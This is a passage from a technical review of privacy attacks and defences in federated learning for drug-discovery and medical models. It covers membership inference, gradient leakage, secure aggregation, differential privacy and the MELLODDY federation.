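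Their attack on the finished trunk adapts the comparison-model idea. The attacker trains a similar trunk on other data, then trains a classifier that uses the 40 numbers to separate members from non-members. The classifier was right 62% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 44% of non-members as members, so it would be of little use for finding members in a long list.

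A second attack uses the summed gradients that partners see during training, even with secure aggregation. A molecule's fingerprint fills fewer than 70 of the 32,000 slots on average, and an empty slot adds nothing to the gradients of the weights attached to it. The attacker checks whether, for each slot the candidate fills, more than half of the weights have a non-zero gradient. This requires no comparison models, similar data or label. The attack detected the candidate in every batch that contained it and was 82% accurate overall, so it raised a false alarm for about 35% of the batches without the candidate. A compound made of common fragments would be wrongly detected whenever the other molecules in the batch contained all of those fragments between them.

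The third attack identifies a compound's owner by checking whether the compound stops being detectable after a company leaves the federation. In one simulation, the gradient attack detected a compound in 26 of the 30 epochs before its owner left and in none of the 30 after. The odds of that happening by chance are about four in ten trillion. The result would be less clear if a remaining partner had the same compound.

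Pejo and colleagues estimate a 93% chance that at least one of the first two attacks succeeds, treating the attacks' accuracies as independent probabilities of success. The estimate is too high, since the same formula would give two attacks that guess by coin toss a 75% chance of success. Their conclusion that the risk needs attention doesn't depend on this estimate, because the gradient attack takes few resources and the attacker can repeat it every round.

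Pejo and colleagues advise keeping the same members throughout training, using secure aggregation and larger batches, randomly switching off more of the network's inputs during training, and setting small entries in each update to zero. The last measure reduced the trunk attack's accuracy to 54% and the gradient attack's to 50%, the level of chance, and slightly improved the model. They rejected differential privacy because the noise needed for a meaningful guarantee ruined the predictions. The recommended measures offer no such guarantee, and the researchers tested them only against their own attacks.

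### Extracting molecules without a list of candidates

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Molecular Pre-trained Models*, tried to recover training molecules from pre-trained models without having those molecules in advance. Such models learn general patterns from unlabelled molecules and return a vector for any molecule a user submits. In their scenario, a company pays a rival for access to its model and then tries to recover the rival's data.

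The attacker starts from a ring R and attaches one of 91 common chemical groups, M, to form a candidate G. The score for the candidate is

similarity of f(G) to αf(R) + (1 − α)f(M)

where f is the vector the model returns and α is a number between 0 and 1. The idea is that if R and M occurred together in the training data, the vector of the whole should resemble a blend of the vectors of its parts. The attacker uses 20,000 other molecules to tune the score, and a further network learns which groups to attach and where.

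The training data were two million molecules from ZINC15, a public database. Across nine models, 49% of the molecules that the attack proposed were in the training data on average. But Huang and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by how easy they would be to make, which involves no queries to the model at all. For GraphCL, one of the nine models, the results were:

| Proposed molecules | Attack | Ease of synthesis, no queries | Random choice |
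|---|---|---|---|
| Ring plus one group, top 50 | 50% | 43% | 5% |
| Ring plus one group, top 100 | 35% | 21% | 9% |
| Ring plus two groups, top 100 | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Ring plus two groups, top 200 | 51% | 30% | 7% |

Much of the attack's success on this model therefore seems to come from proposing simple molecules that any large collection is likely to contain. The attack did better on some other models, reaching 76% on one, so the queries do help somewhat.

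It is less clear that they reveal what the model memorised. The attacker tunes the score to recognise the 20,000 extra molecules, which Huang and colleagues describe as additional to the training data. If the model never trained on these molecules, the tuning can only fit the score to what ZINC15 molecules tend to look like, not to what a memorised molecule looks like. Running the attack on a model trained on a different two million molecules, and checking the proposals against the original two million, would show whether the matches depend on memorisation. A secret drug candidate is also likely to be more complicated than a ring with one or two common groups.

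Later work has turned to models that generate molecules, where extraction is more direct. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) presents attacks that reconstruct training graphs, infer their properties and test membership, with two molecular collections among its six datasets. Overtrained generators may reveal training molecules without any attack. *OLEDLM* (2026) describes a language model that designs molecules for OLED displays. After 20 epochs of training on labelled examples, only 58.0% of its output was new, compared with 89.4% after less training, so about 42% of its proposals were copies of training molecules. If drug companies jointly trained a generator that badly overfitted, each partner could collect the others' compounds by running it.

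### When a competitor would have the right candidate

If a model only predicts properties, an attacker still has to supply the molecules to test. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, which is too many for a competitor to try. But patents can narrow the search considerably, because they often claim a core structure with several positions where the attached group can vary. Three such positions with 50 plausible groups each would give 125,000 candidates, which a computer can list and test quickly.

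The competitor would get many false alarms. If 20 of these variants are in the training data and all belong to the more exposed minority class, the rates in the blood-brain example would give about two correct hits and 145 false ones. False alarms could be even more frequent, because Krüger and colleagues measured them on randomly chosen molecules, and a model trained on one variant may also be unusually confident about very similar molecules. A false alarm of that kind might still help the competitor by pointing to the right chemical series. Krüger and colleagues suggest testing for a shared core structure instead of a single molecule, which could be easier, but they have not tried it.

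The competitor also needs the candidate's label, which both LiRA and RMIA use. If the compound exists only on a computer, the competitor would have to guess the result of the company's experiment or try both possible results and accept more false alarms.

A membership test is more useful for a short list of compounds. Before starting an expensive programme on five compounds, a company might want to know whether a partner is already working on any of them. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the partner is working on one particular compound. If the test finds 3% of members and wrongly flags one in 860 non-members, a hit would raise that probability to about 87%. But the test would miss 97% of the compounds the partner has, so the company would learn almost nothing from a negative result.

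*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference attacks are a threat only if their precision is very high and the data meet conditions that are often improbable. The argument about data conditions is weaker for compounds than for patients, because a company's interest in a compound is itself a secret.

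## Tests of protections and what they cost

An institution can hide its update from the server, or change the update so that it reveals less about any one record. Hiding updates barely reduces accuracy, but the finished model reveals as much as it would have otherwise. Changing them, usually by adding random noise, can also protect against partners and later users, but it makes the model less accurate.

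### How masks cancel in a sum

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any individual update. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, or mask, for every entry of the update. One client adds the mask to its own value and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three drug companies, A, B and C, have the values 5, 2 and 4 for one entry. A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 56. Results wrap around at 100, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 123 becomes 23 and −133 becomes 67.

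| Company | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37 +81 | 23 |
| B | 2 | −37 +56 | 21 |
| C | 4 | −81 −56 | 67 |
| Total | 11 | 0 | 111, which becomes 11 |

The server gets the correct total, 11. It cannot infer anything about company A's true value from the 23, because with random masks any value could have produced that number.

Real updates contain decimals, so the companies first convert them to whole numbers and use a much larger wrap-around point. Each pair of companies needs to exchange only one short secret, from which both generate all their masks, so ten companies need 45 secrets. If a company drops out after the others have sent their numbers, the masks it shares with them no longer cancel. Large federations need extra steps to repair this, while a small one can repeat the round.

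### What the total still reveals

When only two companies take part, masks don't protect either company's update from the other, because each can subtract its own update from the total. In a federation of ten, nine companies would have to collude to isolate the tenth's update. Eight colluding companies would get only the sum of the other two's updates.

A malicious server could also isolate one company's update. It could send out the same model twice, leave the company out of the second round and subtract the second total from the first. If the companies compute their gradients on all their data, the difference is exactly the missing company's update. The server could also send the other companies a sabotaged model whose neurons always output zero, so that almost all of the total gradient comes from the target. A fixed list of members prevents the first attack, and the companies can detect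 the second by comparing the models they received.

The total of the gradients is in effect the gradient of one large batch, so its safety depends on how many records are in it. If ten companies each sent a gradient from a single 18-atom molecule, the span test of Drencheva and colleagues could still identify the kinds of atom in the molecules, though not which company they came from.

Secure aggregation also combines the companies' label mixes into one for the whole federation. Combining them hides a single company's hit rate much better when there are ten companies than when there are three.

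Because the masks cancel exactly, the finished model is the same as it would be without them, apart from small rounding errors. A partner can therefore run the same membership tests on it.

### Encryption and sealed hardware

With homomorphic encryption, the clients encrypt their updates, the server adds them together without decrypting them, and the clients decrypt the result. The server never sees the total or the finished model, whereas with secure aggregation it sees both. This would suit companies that hire an outside firm to run the server but don't want that firm to have the model.

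If all clients share one decryption key, a single client working with the server can decrypt everyone's update, which is worse than under secure aggregation. Splitting the key so that several clients must cooperate to decrypt anything avoids this but adds work.

Encryption also makes numbers much larger. In the Paillier scheme, a common choice for adding encrypted numbers, a 2,048-bit key turns each number into 4,096 bits, 128 times the size of an ordinary 32-bit number. Packing several numbers into one ciphertext reduces this overhead. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes homomorphic encryption and similar methods as strong in theory but requiring a lot of computation and communication, and secure aggregation as a practical middle ground.

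Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a processor, or enclave, that even the computer's operator should be unable to read. The clients check a signed statement of which program the enclave runs, then send it encrypted updates that only it can open. The enclave can handle the updates at nearly normal speed and inspect each one for signs of tampering, which is very difficult when updates are masked. But the clients have to trust the manufacturer, and in 2018 researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract secrets from Intel's enclaves.

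All three methods protect against the server, but none limits what partners can learn from the model they trained together. Limiting that requires changing the model.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

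Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ, often around one in a million. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The guarantee holds against any attack, including those not yet invented, whatever information the attacker already has.

The formula also limits membership inference directly. If an attacker wrongly flags a share f of non-members, the share of members the attacker can find is at most e^ε × f + δ. Ignoring δ, this gives:

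| ε | e^ε | Highest probability of membership, starting from 50% | Most members found at 0.1% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 3.6 | 37 | 97% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | No useful limit |
| 34.3 | About 800 trillion | Practically 100% | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. When the model had no such protection, Krüger and colleagues typically found between 1% and 3% of the molecules in their blood-brain data, with a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 860. At the same false-positive rate, a guarantee with ε = 3.6 would allow an attack to find up to 4.3%. A company that wants to guarantee that attacks will find fewer molecules than they do today therefore needs a small ε, which requires a lot of noise.

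### What counts as one record

The differential privacy guarantee covers only what the federation has defined as a record. Xia and colleagues distinguish edge-level, node-level and graph-level versions, in which the two datasets being compared differ by one edge, one node with all its edges, or one entire graph. Hospitals may need a fourth version that covers all of a patient's graphs when there are several, and a federation can also treat all of a client's data as one record.

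| One record is | What the guarantee hides | What it can leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| An edge | One link between two patients | That the patients are in the network, and their test results |
| A node | One patient's results and links | Patterns that many patients share |
| A graph | One molecule or one brain scan | A series of similar molecules, or a patient with several scans |
| A patient | All of that patient's graphs | The hospital's overall mix of patients |
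| A client | One institution's whole contribution | Patterns that the institutions share |

If a hospital guarantees ε = 2 per scan, a patient with five scans has a guarantee of only about ε = 10. The limit on how much the patient's data can change the probability of any output rises from a factor of about 7 for one scan to about 22,000 for all five. The hospital can fix this by treating all of one patient's scans as a single record, but it can't include scans from another hospital unless the two first work out which patients they share. Drug companies have a similar problem, because a guarantee for one molecule gives almost no protection to a series of 40 variants, which together may reveal the company's programme.

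Protecting a whole client, which seems ideal for a drug company, is difficult because there are too few other clients to mask its contribution. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), a study of hospital care units, reports an ε between 100,000 and a million for client-level protection, which offers no practical privacy. For protection of individual patients, ε ranged from single digits to the low double digits.

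With node-level privacy, the difficulty is that the noise has to hide one patient's effect on many people's predictions at once. If everyone in a patient network has at most ten links, a two-layer GCN can carry one patient's results into the predictions for up to 101 people, including the patient. DP-GNN, the node-level method that *EC-LDA* tests, therefore limits how many links each node can have, which discards some of the information that makes the graph useful.

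Adding noise to each patient's vector has a more basic problem, because a vector that barely depends on the patient's own record can't be much use for predicting that patient's disease. Xia and colleagues describe a proof that private node vectors of this kind cannot offer both strong privacy and acceptable accuracy. They report better results on seven standard node-prediction tasks with a design that handles features and links separately.

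A GNN with private weights may still reveal a hospital's links after training, because it can use the real links whenever it makes a prediction. A privacy guarantee for patient networks therefore has to cover the predictions as well as the weights.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

The usual way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD. For molecules or brain maps, where each graph is a separate record, a client does the following:

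1. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size.
4. It keeps a running total of the privacy loss over all steps, and stops before ε exceeds the chosen limit.

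The guarantee depends on clipping, because without it one unusual molecule could have a gradient too large for the noise to hide. This matters particularly in drug screening, where training often gives extra weight to the few active compounds.

How much the noise harms training depends heavily on the amount of data. With a noise multiplier of σ = 1 and a clipping bound of C = 1, the noise in a layer of 90,000 weights has a length of about 300, because its length grows with the square root of the number of weights. The clipped gradients of 50 molecules add up to a length of at most 50, so the noise is at least six times larger. With 8,000 molecules in the batch, the gradients could add up to a length of 8,000, while the noise would stay at about 300. The noise also partly averages out over many steps, which is why training can work at all, but it will usually harm a model trained on a few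 hundred molecules much more than one trained on 100,000.

If each client adds its noise before sending anything, the privacy guarantee holds against the server, the other clients and later users. Clients can lose less accuracy by combining this with secure aggregation. Ten clients, for example, can each add a tenth of the required noise variance, so that only the total has the full amount. But if nine of them collude, they can subtract their own noise from the total, which leaves too little to protect the tenth.

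### Accuracy losses on medical data

The clearest recent measurements come from medical data that are not graphs. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices* (2026) reports that the better of two models tested on heart recordings had an AUC of 0.741 without privacy noise and about 0.610 at ε = 1. Since chance is 0.5, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Raising ε from 4 to 8 improved the AUC by only 0.022. The noise mainly reduced accuracy, adding just three to six seconds to each round.

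In the mortality study, the AUC for predicting which patients would die barely changed, from 0.898 to 0.896. But training took several times as long, and the area under the precision-recall curve and the F1 score both fell. Those two measures depend more on whether the patients the model flags are at risk. Because few patients died, a model could rank the whole group almost as well as before while making more mistakes about the patients at highest risk. A drug company looking for a few active compounds among thousands of inactive ones would face the same problem, and should check more than the AUC before accepting a privacy setting as harmless.

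*iGRAIL* (2026) tests a system for training on health records. On a cancer dataset, more than doubling the noise cut ε from 124.9 to 34.3 with little effect on the AUC, but 34.3 is still a weak guarantee. The paper rightly warns that it does not mean negligible leakage. The same noise gave ε = 3.6 on two diabetes datasets. The difference may be due to dataset size, since each record in a smaller dataset takes part in a larger share of the training steps.

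In the most relevant result for molecules so far, Pejo and colleagues found that adding enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee ruined their fingerprint model's predictions. Graph models share weights between atoms and may tolerate noise better, but only a direct test on a company's own tasks would show whether they do.

Some methods for medical graphs add noise without aiming for a privacy guarantee. *A Privacy-Preserving Domain Adversarial Federated learning for multi-site brain functional connectivity analysis* (2025) describes a four-layer GCN for brain maps from ABIDE, a collection of scans of people with and without autism. Each site adds noise in proportion to the spread of its model's weights. That spread has no fixed relation to how much one patient's data can change the weights, so ε can't be calculated from the noise alone.

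### GraphDLG against noise

Wei and colleagues tested their attack on MUTAG molecules with noise in the gradients, in the activations (the outputs of the GCN layers) or in both, with half the variance in each. The table shows the attacker's accuracy on atom types, followed by the AUC for structure:

| Noise level | In the gradients | In the activations | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74%, 0.90 | 74%, 0.90 | 74%, 0.90 |
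| 0.1 | 37%, 0.89 | 74%, 0.88 | 45%, 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 25%, 0.88 | 74%, 0.85 | 29%, 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 21%, 0.83 | 74%, 0.81 | 21%, 0.83 |

Gradient noise disrupted the atom types much more than the structure, while activation noise affected only the structure. Wei and colleagues recommend using both because the combination lowered both scores.

The fall in atom-type accuracy probably overstates the protection. An attacker who sees that the gradient is too noisy can ignore it and guess carbon for every atom, which would score far better than 25% on MUTAG.

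Noise in a company's gradients also cannot remove what the attacker already knows about real molecules. That knowledge could explain why the structure AUC stayed at 0.88 when the noise had already destroyed the information about atom types. The lower scores at higher noise don't prove that the structure came from the gradient. A decoder can produce worse structures because the noisy vector is unlike its training data, and an attacker could avoid this by replacing the vector with a typical one.

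Wei and colleagues did not report clipping, a value of ε, or how much accuracy the shared model lost. Their tests show which parts of one attack are sensitive to noise, but a company could not use the noise levels they tested to choose its own.

GRAIN, which rebuilds molecules exactly, would probably be easier to disrupt with noise, because it accepts an atom only if its vector fits the gradient almost perfectly. Very small amounts of noise might not stop it, though, because an attacker could keep the strongest patterns in the gradient, discard the weak ones as noise and loosen the test slightly.

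### Removing small gradients

Pruning sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero before the client sends it. It was originally meant to reduce communication, and it is attractive as a defence because models often train well without those entries. It did little against GraphDLG: the recovery of atom features worsened noticeably only when Wei and colleagues removed 99% of the entries, and even then the structure score hardly changed.

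Pruning keeps the largest entries of a gradient update, which are often the most informative. If a weight's gradient and the bias gradient both survive, dividing the first by the second still gives the exact input for that weight. Pruning worked much better in experiments by Pejo and colleagues, where it reduced a membership attack to chance. But that attack only checked which entries were non-zero, and pruning alters that pattern, so a different attack on the same update might still succeed.

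### Protecting a label mix

Differential privacy for single records is poorly suited to hiding a statistic about thousands of records. If 2% of a company's 8,000 compounds are active, removing one compound hardly changes that hit rate, so a procedure can protect every compound and still reveal the rate.

In the *EC-LDA* attack, a malicious server shrinks the model's weights to infer the mix of labels in each client's data. The attack was almost as accurate with node-level differential privacy as without it, at every ε tested. According to the paper, this is because the attacker adds up many entries of the last layer's gradient, so positive and negative noise cancel. The noise cancels only partly, but the signal grows faster than the noise. If 64 entries contain similar signals, adding them makes the signal 64 times larger and the noise only about eight times larger.

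Adding noise to the labels before training reduced the attack's accuracy, because the server then recovered the mix of the noisy labels. But a server that knows how the client changed the labels can correct for the noise. Suppose the client flips 10% of its labels at random, which corresponds to ε of about 2.2 for each label. The share of "active" labels rises from 2% to 11.6%. The server can subtract 10 percentage points and divide by 0.8 to recover the original 2% hit rate, usually to within half a percentage point for 8,000 compounds, although individual labels remain uncertain.

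Nakarmi and colleagues tested three defences against Fed-Listing, their attack by an honest-but-curious server, using a GCN on the citation network Cora. Noise in the gradients worked only at levels that also ruined the model. As the noise level rose from 0.5 to 3, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 47%, and the attack broke down only from about 2.5 upwards. With differential privacy, the attack generally improved as ε grew, though it did worse at 2 and 3, which may be chance variation in a test on one network. (Their summary gives a larger ε as an example of a stronger defence, but a larger ε means less noise.)

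Pruning worked better in this test. The attack's error is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the estimated and true mixes, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The error reached 0.118 when clients kept about half of their gradient entries, compared with 0.001 to 0.035 in the main tests on Cora. Keeping only a tenth of the entries cut the model's accuracy from 73% to 55%. An attacker who knows about the pruning could also apply it to the simulated federations used to train the attack, which might recover some of the attack's lost accuracy.

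LPIA infers only a client's most or least common label. Bai and colleagues report that it remained highly effective under differential privacy and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), as long as the shared model lost little accuracy. A company that needs to hide its hit rate would probably do better to use secure aggregation with many partners, or to train on a selection of compounds with a different share of active ones.

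### Defending links against a malicious member

GALIA, in which one member disturbs the training to find links, is a different kind of problem because the attacker never needs to see another hospital's update. Masks and encryption therefore do nothing to stop it. Yang and colleagues did not test it against noise. They tested methods that look for suspicious updates or limit their influence, with these results for a GCN on Cora:

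| Defence | How it works | GALIA's precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 95% |
| Median | Uses the middle value of each entry | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values | 88% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients with very similar updates | 86% |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps the updates closest to the others | 85% |
| Fang | Rejects updates that make the model worse | 79% |
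| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from the server's own trusted data | 76% |
| FLDetector | Removes clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones | 70% |

FoolsGold looks for several attackers acting alike, so it is poorly suited to detecting a single malicious hospital. FLDetector worked best, but the attack's precision still stayed above 62% on all five networks. With FLDetector, the model's accuracy during the attack was about 82%, compared with 71% without a defence. FLTrust needs a trusted dataset on the server, which in a hospital federation would mean giving the coordinator some patient records.

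Every defence in this table also needs to see or compare the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A federation that wants protection from both a curious server and a malicious member therefore cannot simply combine the two. It can run the checks inside an enclave or require cryptographic proofs that each update meets certain limits, though the proofs add computation.

Hospitals could also reduce the overlap between their data. GALIA's precision on Cora rose from 90% to 97.5% as the share of overlapping nodes went from 20% to 40%. But patients who appear at several hospitals are often the reason for joining the networks.

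Yang and colleagues argue that differential privacy may not be enough either, because the added noise spreads through the graph and builds up over many rounds. This criticism is fair when the noise level is arbitrary. But a true edge-level guarantee would limit GALIA like any other attack, provided it covered all the rounds and the predictions that the attacker can request. It is not yet known whether a model with such a guarantee would still be accurate enough to use.

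Even then, the guarantee would apply to one link at a time. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) addresses attackers who try to infer the structure of the whole graph. It combines its own defence with four edge-level methods, at ε of 1, 5 and 9, and reports a good balance between leakage and accuracy. The tests measure leakage under three attacks, so they provide less general assurance than a guarantee for the whole structure would.

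Hospitals that exchange vectors for linked patients need to protect those vectors too. *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers a guarantee called metric privacy, under which two records are harder to tell apart the more similar they are. It also tests an attack that searches for the features that would produce a shared vector. Not sharing the vectors made the model much less accurate. Metric privacy reduces accuracy less than full differential privacy does, but it gives less protection to unusual patients, such as those with a rare disease, because their records differ more from everyone else's.

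### Noise at right angles to the gradient

NODE, a defence that Ren and Zhang proposed in November 2026, is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy by adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient. This keeps the part that improves the model intact, whereas ordinary noise pushes the gradient in all directions, including backwards.

If the gradient is (3, 4), the direction (−4, 3) is at right angles to it, and adding three times that direction gives (−9, 13). The result looks very different from the original, but a small enough step along it still reduces the loss. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.32. NODE keeps the cosine similarity fixed throughout training, so the noise shrinks along with the gradient as the model improves. In DP-SGD, the noise stays the same size, and Ren and Zhang show that this keeps their theoretical bound on the remaining error above zero, however long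 training continues.

The paper reports that NODE balanced privacy and accuracy better than existing defences in tests on photographs and chest X-rays against five gradient inversion attacks. It also proves that a record recovered from the altered gradient must differ from the true one by a minimum amount that grows with the noise. The proof assumes that the attacker looks for a record whose gradient equals the altered one, which an attacker who knew about NODE would not do.

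The fixed angle could help such an attacker. If a company sends the gradient of a single molecule, a competitor who suspects which compound it is can compute that compound's gradient and measure its cosine similarity with the altered gradient. If the similarity exactly matches the fixed value, the guess is almost certainly right. The noise in DP-SGD would make this test less reliable, because it also changes the gradient along its original direction. NODE is safer when the batch contains thousands of molecules, because the competitor would need to know nearly all of them. However, it does not offer differential privacy, and drug companies should not treat it as a substitute.

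### Matching protections to threats

No single method protects against every observer. A federation of drug companies worried that the server could inspect individual members' updates needs secure aggregation first, while one that plans to sell its model needs to limit what the model reveals about its training data.

| Protection | Whom it can stop | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
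|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | The server and eavesdroppers | Each client's update, and so its graphs and label mix | Totals in very small federations, and the finished model | Coordination, and no easy screening of updates |
| Homomorphic encryption | The server and eavesdroppers | Updates, totals and the model, as far as the server is concerned | The finished model, and all updates if the server gets the key | Computation and communication |
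| Trusted hardware | The server's operator and eavesdroppers | Each client's update | The finished model, and anything a hardware flaw reveals | Special equipment and trust in its maker |
| Differential privacy, with noise added by each client | All observers | Single links, patients or molecules, depending on the definition of a record | Label mixes and groups of related records | Accuracy, especially with little data |
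| Noise without clipping and accounting | Some attackers who see updates | Atom features better than structure, in tests on MUTAG | Unknown for new attacks | Accuracy |
| Pruning | A few specific attacks | Membership, in tests on fingerprints | Graph structure and most features | Little accuracy at moderate levels |
| Screening of updates | A malicious client | Some links between patients | Most of the links that GALIA finds | The server has to see individual updates |

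## What working federations have recorded

Drug companies have trained shared models on trade secrets. The best-documented federation, MELLODDY, protected its members with secure aggregation and contracts, and chose not to add noise. Later industrial federations have published less about their protections. Hospitals also train models together, mostly on scans and tabular data, but research on federated patient graphs still relies largely on simulations.

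### Ten drug companies in MELLODDY

MELLODDY was a three-year project that ended in 2022. Its members were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier. According to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery*, the EU and industry put 18 million euros into it. The companies wanted to predict how a compound would behave in laboratory tests (assays), such as whether it would block a certain protein.

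*MELLODDY* (2022), which presents the results, reports more than 21 million molecules, 40,000 assays and 2.6 billion data points. Most of the data points came from cruder tests. Oldenhof and colleagues put the main measurements, which mostly test a compound at several concentrations, at about 100 million. About 2 billion more came from auxiliary assays, such as quick screens at a single concentration, which the companies used to train the models but not to score them. The main measurements covered only about one in 8,000 of the 800 billion possible combinations of 20 million compounds and 40,000 assays.

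Each company used shared software on its own premises to convert every molecule into a Morgan fingerprint (also called an extended-connectivity fingerprint). The companies removed the chemical structures and assay names before loading anything onto the platform. Each assay appeared on the platform as a numbered column, and only its owner knew which assay the number referred to.

A fair test keeps similar molecules on the same side of the split between training and test data, because one company's training compound could otherwise reveal the answer for another's test compound. But the companies could not compare their collections to find similar molecules, because *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* points out that knowing which structures resemble a partner's is itself sensitive. The shared software therefore ran on each company's premises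 and assigned that company's molecules to the training or test data there.

### What the companies shared and what they kept

Like the model in the simulation by Pejo and colleagues, MELLODDY's model had a trunk that all ten companies trained together and a private head in each company for its own assays. The gradients for the private head never left the company. This prevented the easiest attack for learning a company's hit rate, which uses the last layer's gradient. The platform also let companies share a head for assays they had in common, such as safety panels run by outside contractors, but the last layer's gradient for those assays would leave the company.

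For every batch, each company computed a gradient for the trunk, and a central server added the ten gradients together. Owkin, a French AI company, managed the cloud account where this took place.

With ordinary secure aggregation, Owkin's server would have seen the total. MELLODDY prevented this by adding an extra mask that all ten companies knew but the server did not. In the earlier example of three companies whose values add up to 11, if each company also adds 20, the server gets 71, and only the companies know to subtract 60. If a company gave the extra mask to the server, the server could work out the total, but not any other company's update.

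Oldenhof and colleagues left out the usual procedure for members who lose their connection, because every company had to take part in every round to prevent attacks that compare totals with and without one member. To save time, the companies sent only a random selection of gradient entries in each round, the same selection for everyone.

### Which attacks apply to MELLODDY

The models took fingerprints as input, so attacks that rebuild graphs from a GNN's gradients, such as GRAIN and GraphDLG, do not apply to them. However, the gradient of a linear layer can still expose the layer's input. In the simplest version that Oldenhof and colleagues describe, the trunk is a single layer without a bias that receives the fingerprint directly. The gradient from one molecule would therefore reveal which fingerprint slots that molecule fills, and Neuraldecipher has shown that a network can often turn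 a fingerprint back into a structure.

The companies in MELLODDY divided their data into 50 or 80 batches per pass. With an average of two million compounds per company, each gradient would have combined roughly 25,000 to 40,000 compounds, although a company with a small collection would have had smaller batches. Published attacks on large batches have not come close to separating that many fingerprints.

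Membership inference is a more realistic threat. Oldenhof and colleagues report that it was more than 90% accurate on a single participant's update. The gradient attack by Pejo and colleagues should produce more false positives on batches this large, although it could still detect a compound with a very rare fragment.

A later federation might well use graphs. *kMoL* presents an open-source library for federated drug discovery and describes GCNs as especially promising for predicting molecular properties. The graph reconstruction experiments would apply directly to a federation that trained GCNs, particularly if it used small batches.

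### What the audit and the risk analysis covered

An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the whole MELLODDY platform, including the cloud set-up. Security experts at each of the ten drug companies then reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten companies approved the platform. At least three of the companies had to review any later change to the code before it went live. Owkin's *MELLODDY project hits its year one goal* (2020) calls the audits an absolute prerequisite for using sensitive data.

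A security audit can show that outsiders cannot easily get in and that the software sends only what it should, but it does not measure how much a correctly sent gradient reveals. The project studied this in a separate risk analysis, using membership inference as the main test. Oldenhof and colleagues reason that if this basic attack fails, attacks that extract more information will probably fail too.

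This reasoning is sensible for reconstructing single compounds but weaker for inferring statistics about a collection. An average over 40,000 compounds can hide every one of them and still show which chemical families a company works on. The private heads protected the hit rates, but the trunk's gradients depend on which fragments are common in a company's collection. Secure aggregation merges that information across ten companies, so it helps hide the makeup of each collection as well as whether a particular compound is in it.

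The analysis also covered only partners who follow the protocol. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company has no real incentive to sabotage a model it wants to use, since manipulated training data can hurt the saboteur more than the others. This is plausible for a company acting on its own behalf, but less so for an intruder or a disloyal employee, neither of whom needs the model to be good.

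Secure aggregation hides which partner trained on a certain compound, but a partner can still discover that someone in the federation did. If that partner knows it did not contribute the compound, it can narrow the source to the other nine companies. That might be enough for a competitor deciding whether to start an expensive programme. Pejo and colleagues showed that a change in membership can also reveal the compound's owner, so Oldenhof and colleagues propose contracts that let companies join or leave only in groups. They consider the remaining risks acceptable.

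The risk analysis of MELLODDY showed that each company's update was open to an accurate membership test even though the company kept its data in-house. Secure aggregation and legal rules were needed to reduce the risk to a level the companies would accept. This supports a narrower claim than that of Mathieu Galtier, the project's coordinator, who told Tech.eu that MELLODDY had shown that "federated learning protects commercially sensitive data".

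### What the companies gained

Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models were typically 4% better at classifying compounds as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating measured values. Each percentage is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the shared models closed, so the gains are smaller than they sound. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the companies' own models on the classification measure, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.71. For measured values, closing 2% of the gap would take a model from explaining 35% of the variation to explaining about 36%.

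Confidence on unfamiliar molecules improved more, by 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the cancer review. Gains were also markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. All ten companies benefited and planned to use the models in their own research. Computing for the third year cost about $1.2 million, a small sum for companies of this size.

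Gains this small help explain why MELLODDY rejected differential privacy. If federation improves a company's model from 0.70 to 0.71, and the noise added for differential privacy lowers that score by more than 0.01, the company would do better training alone. A federation that gains more from sharing could tolerate more noise.

### Protein structures in the AISB network

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) network has nine member drug companies. Apheris, a Berlin company that sells federated learning software, coordinates it. In the network's first joint project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda refined OpenFold3, a model that predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together in three dimensions. Each company contributed several thousand structures that it had determined by experiment.

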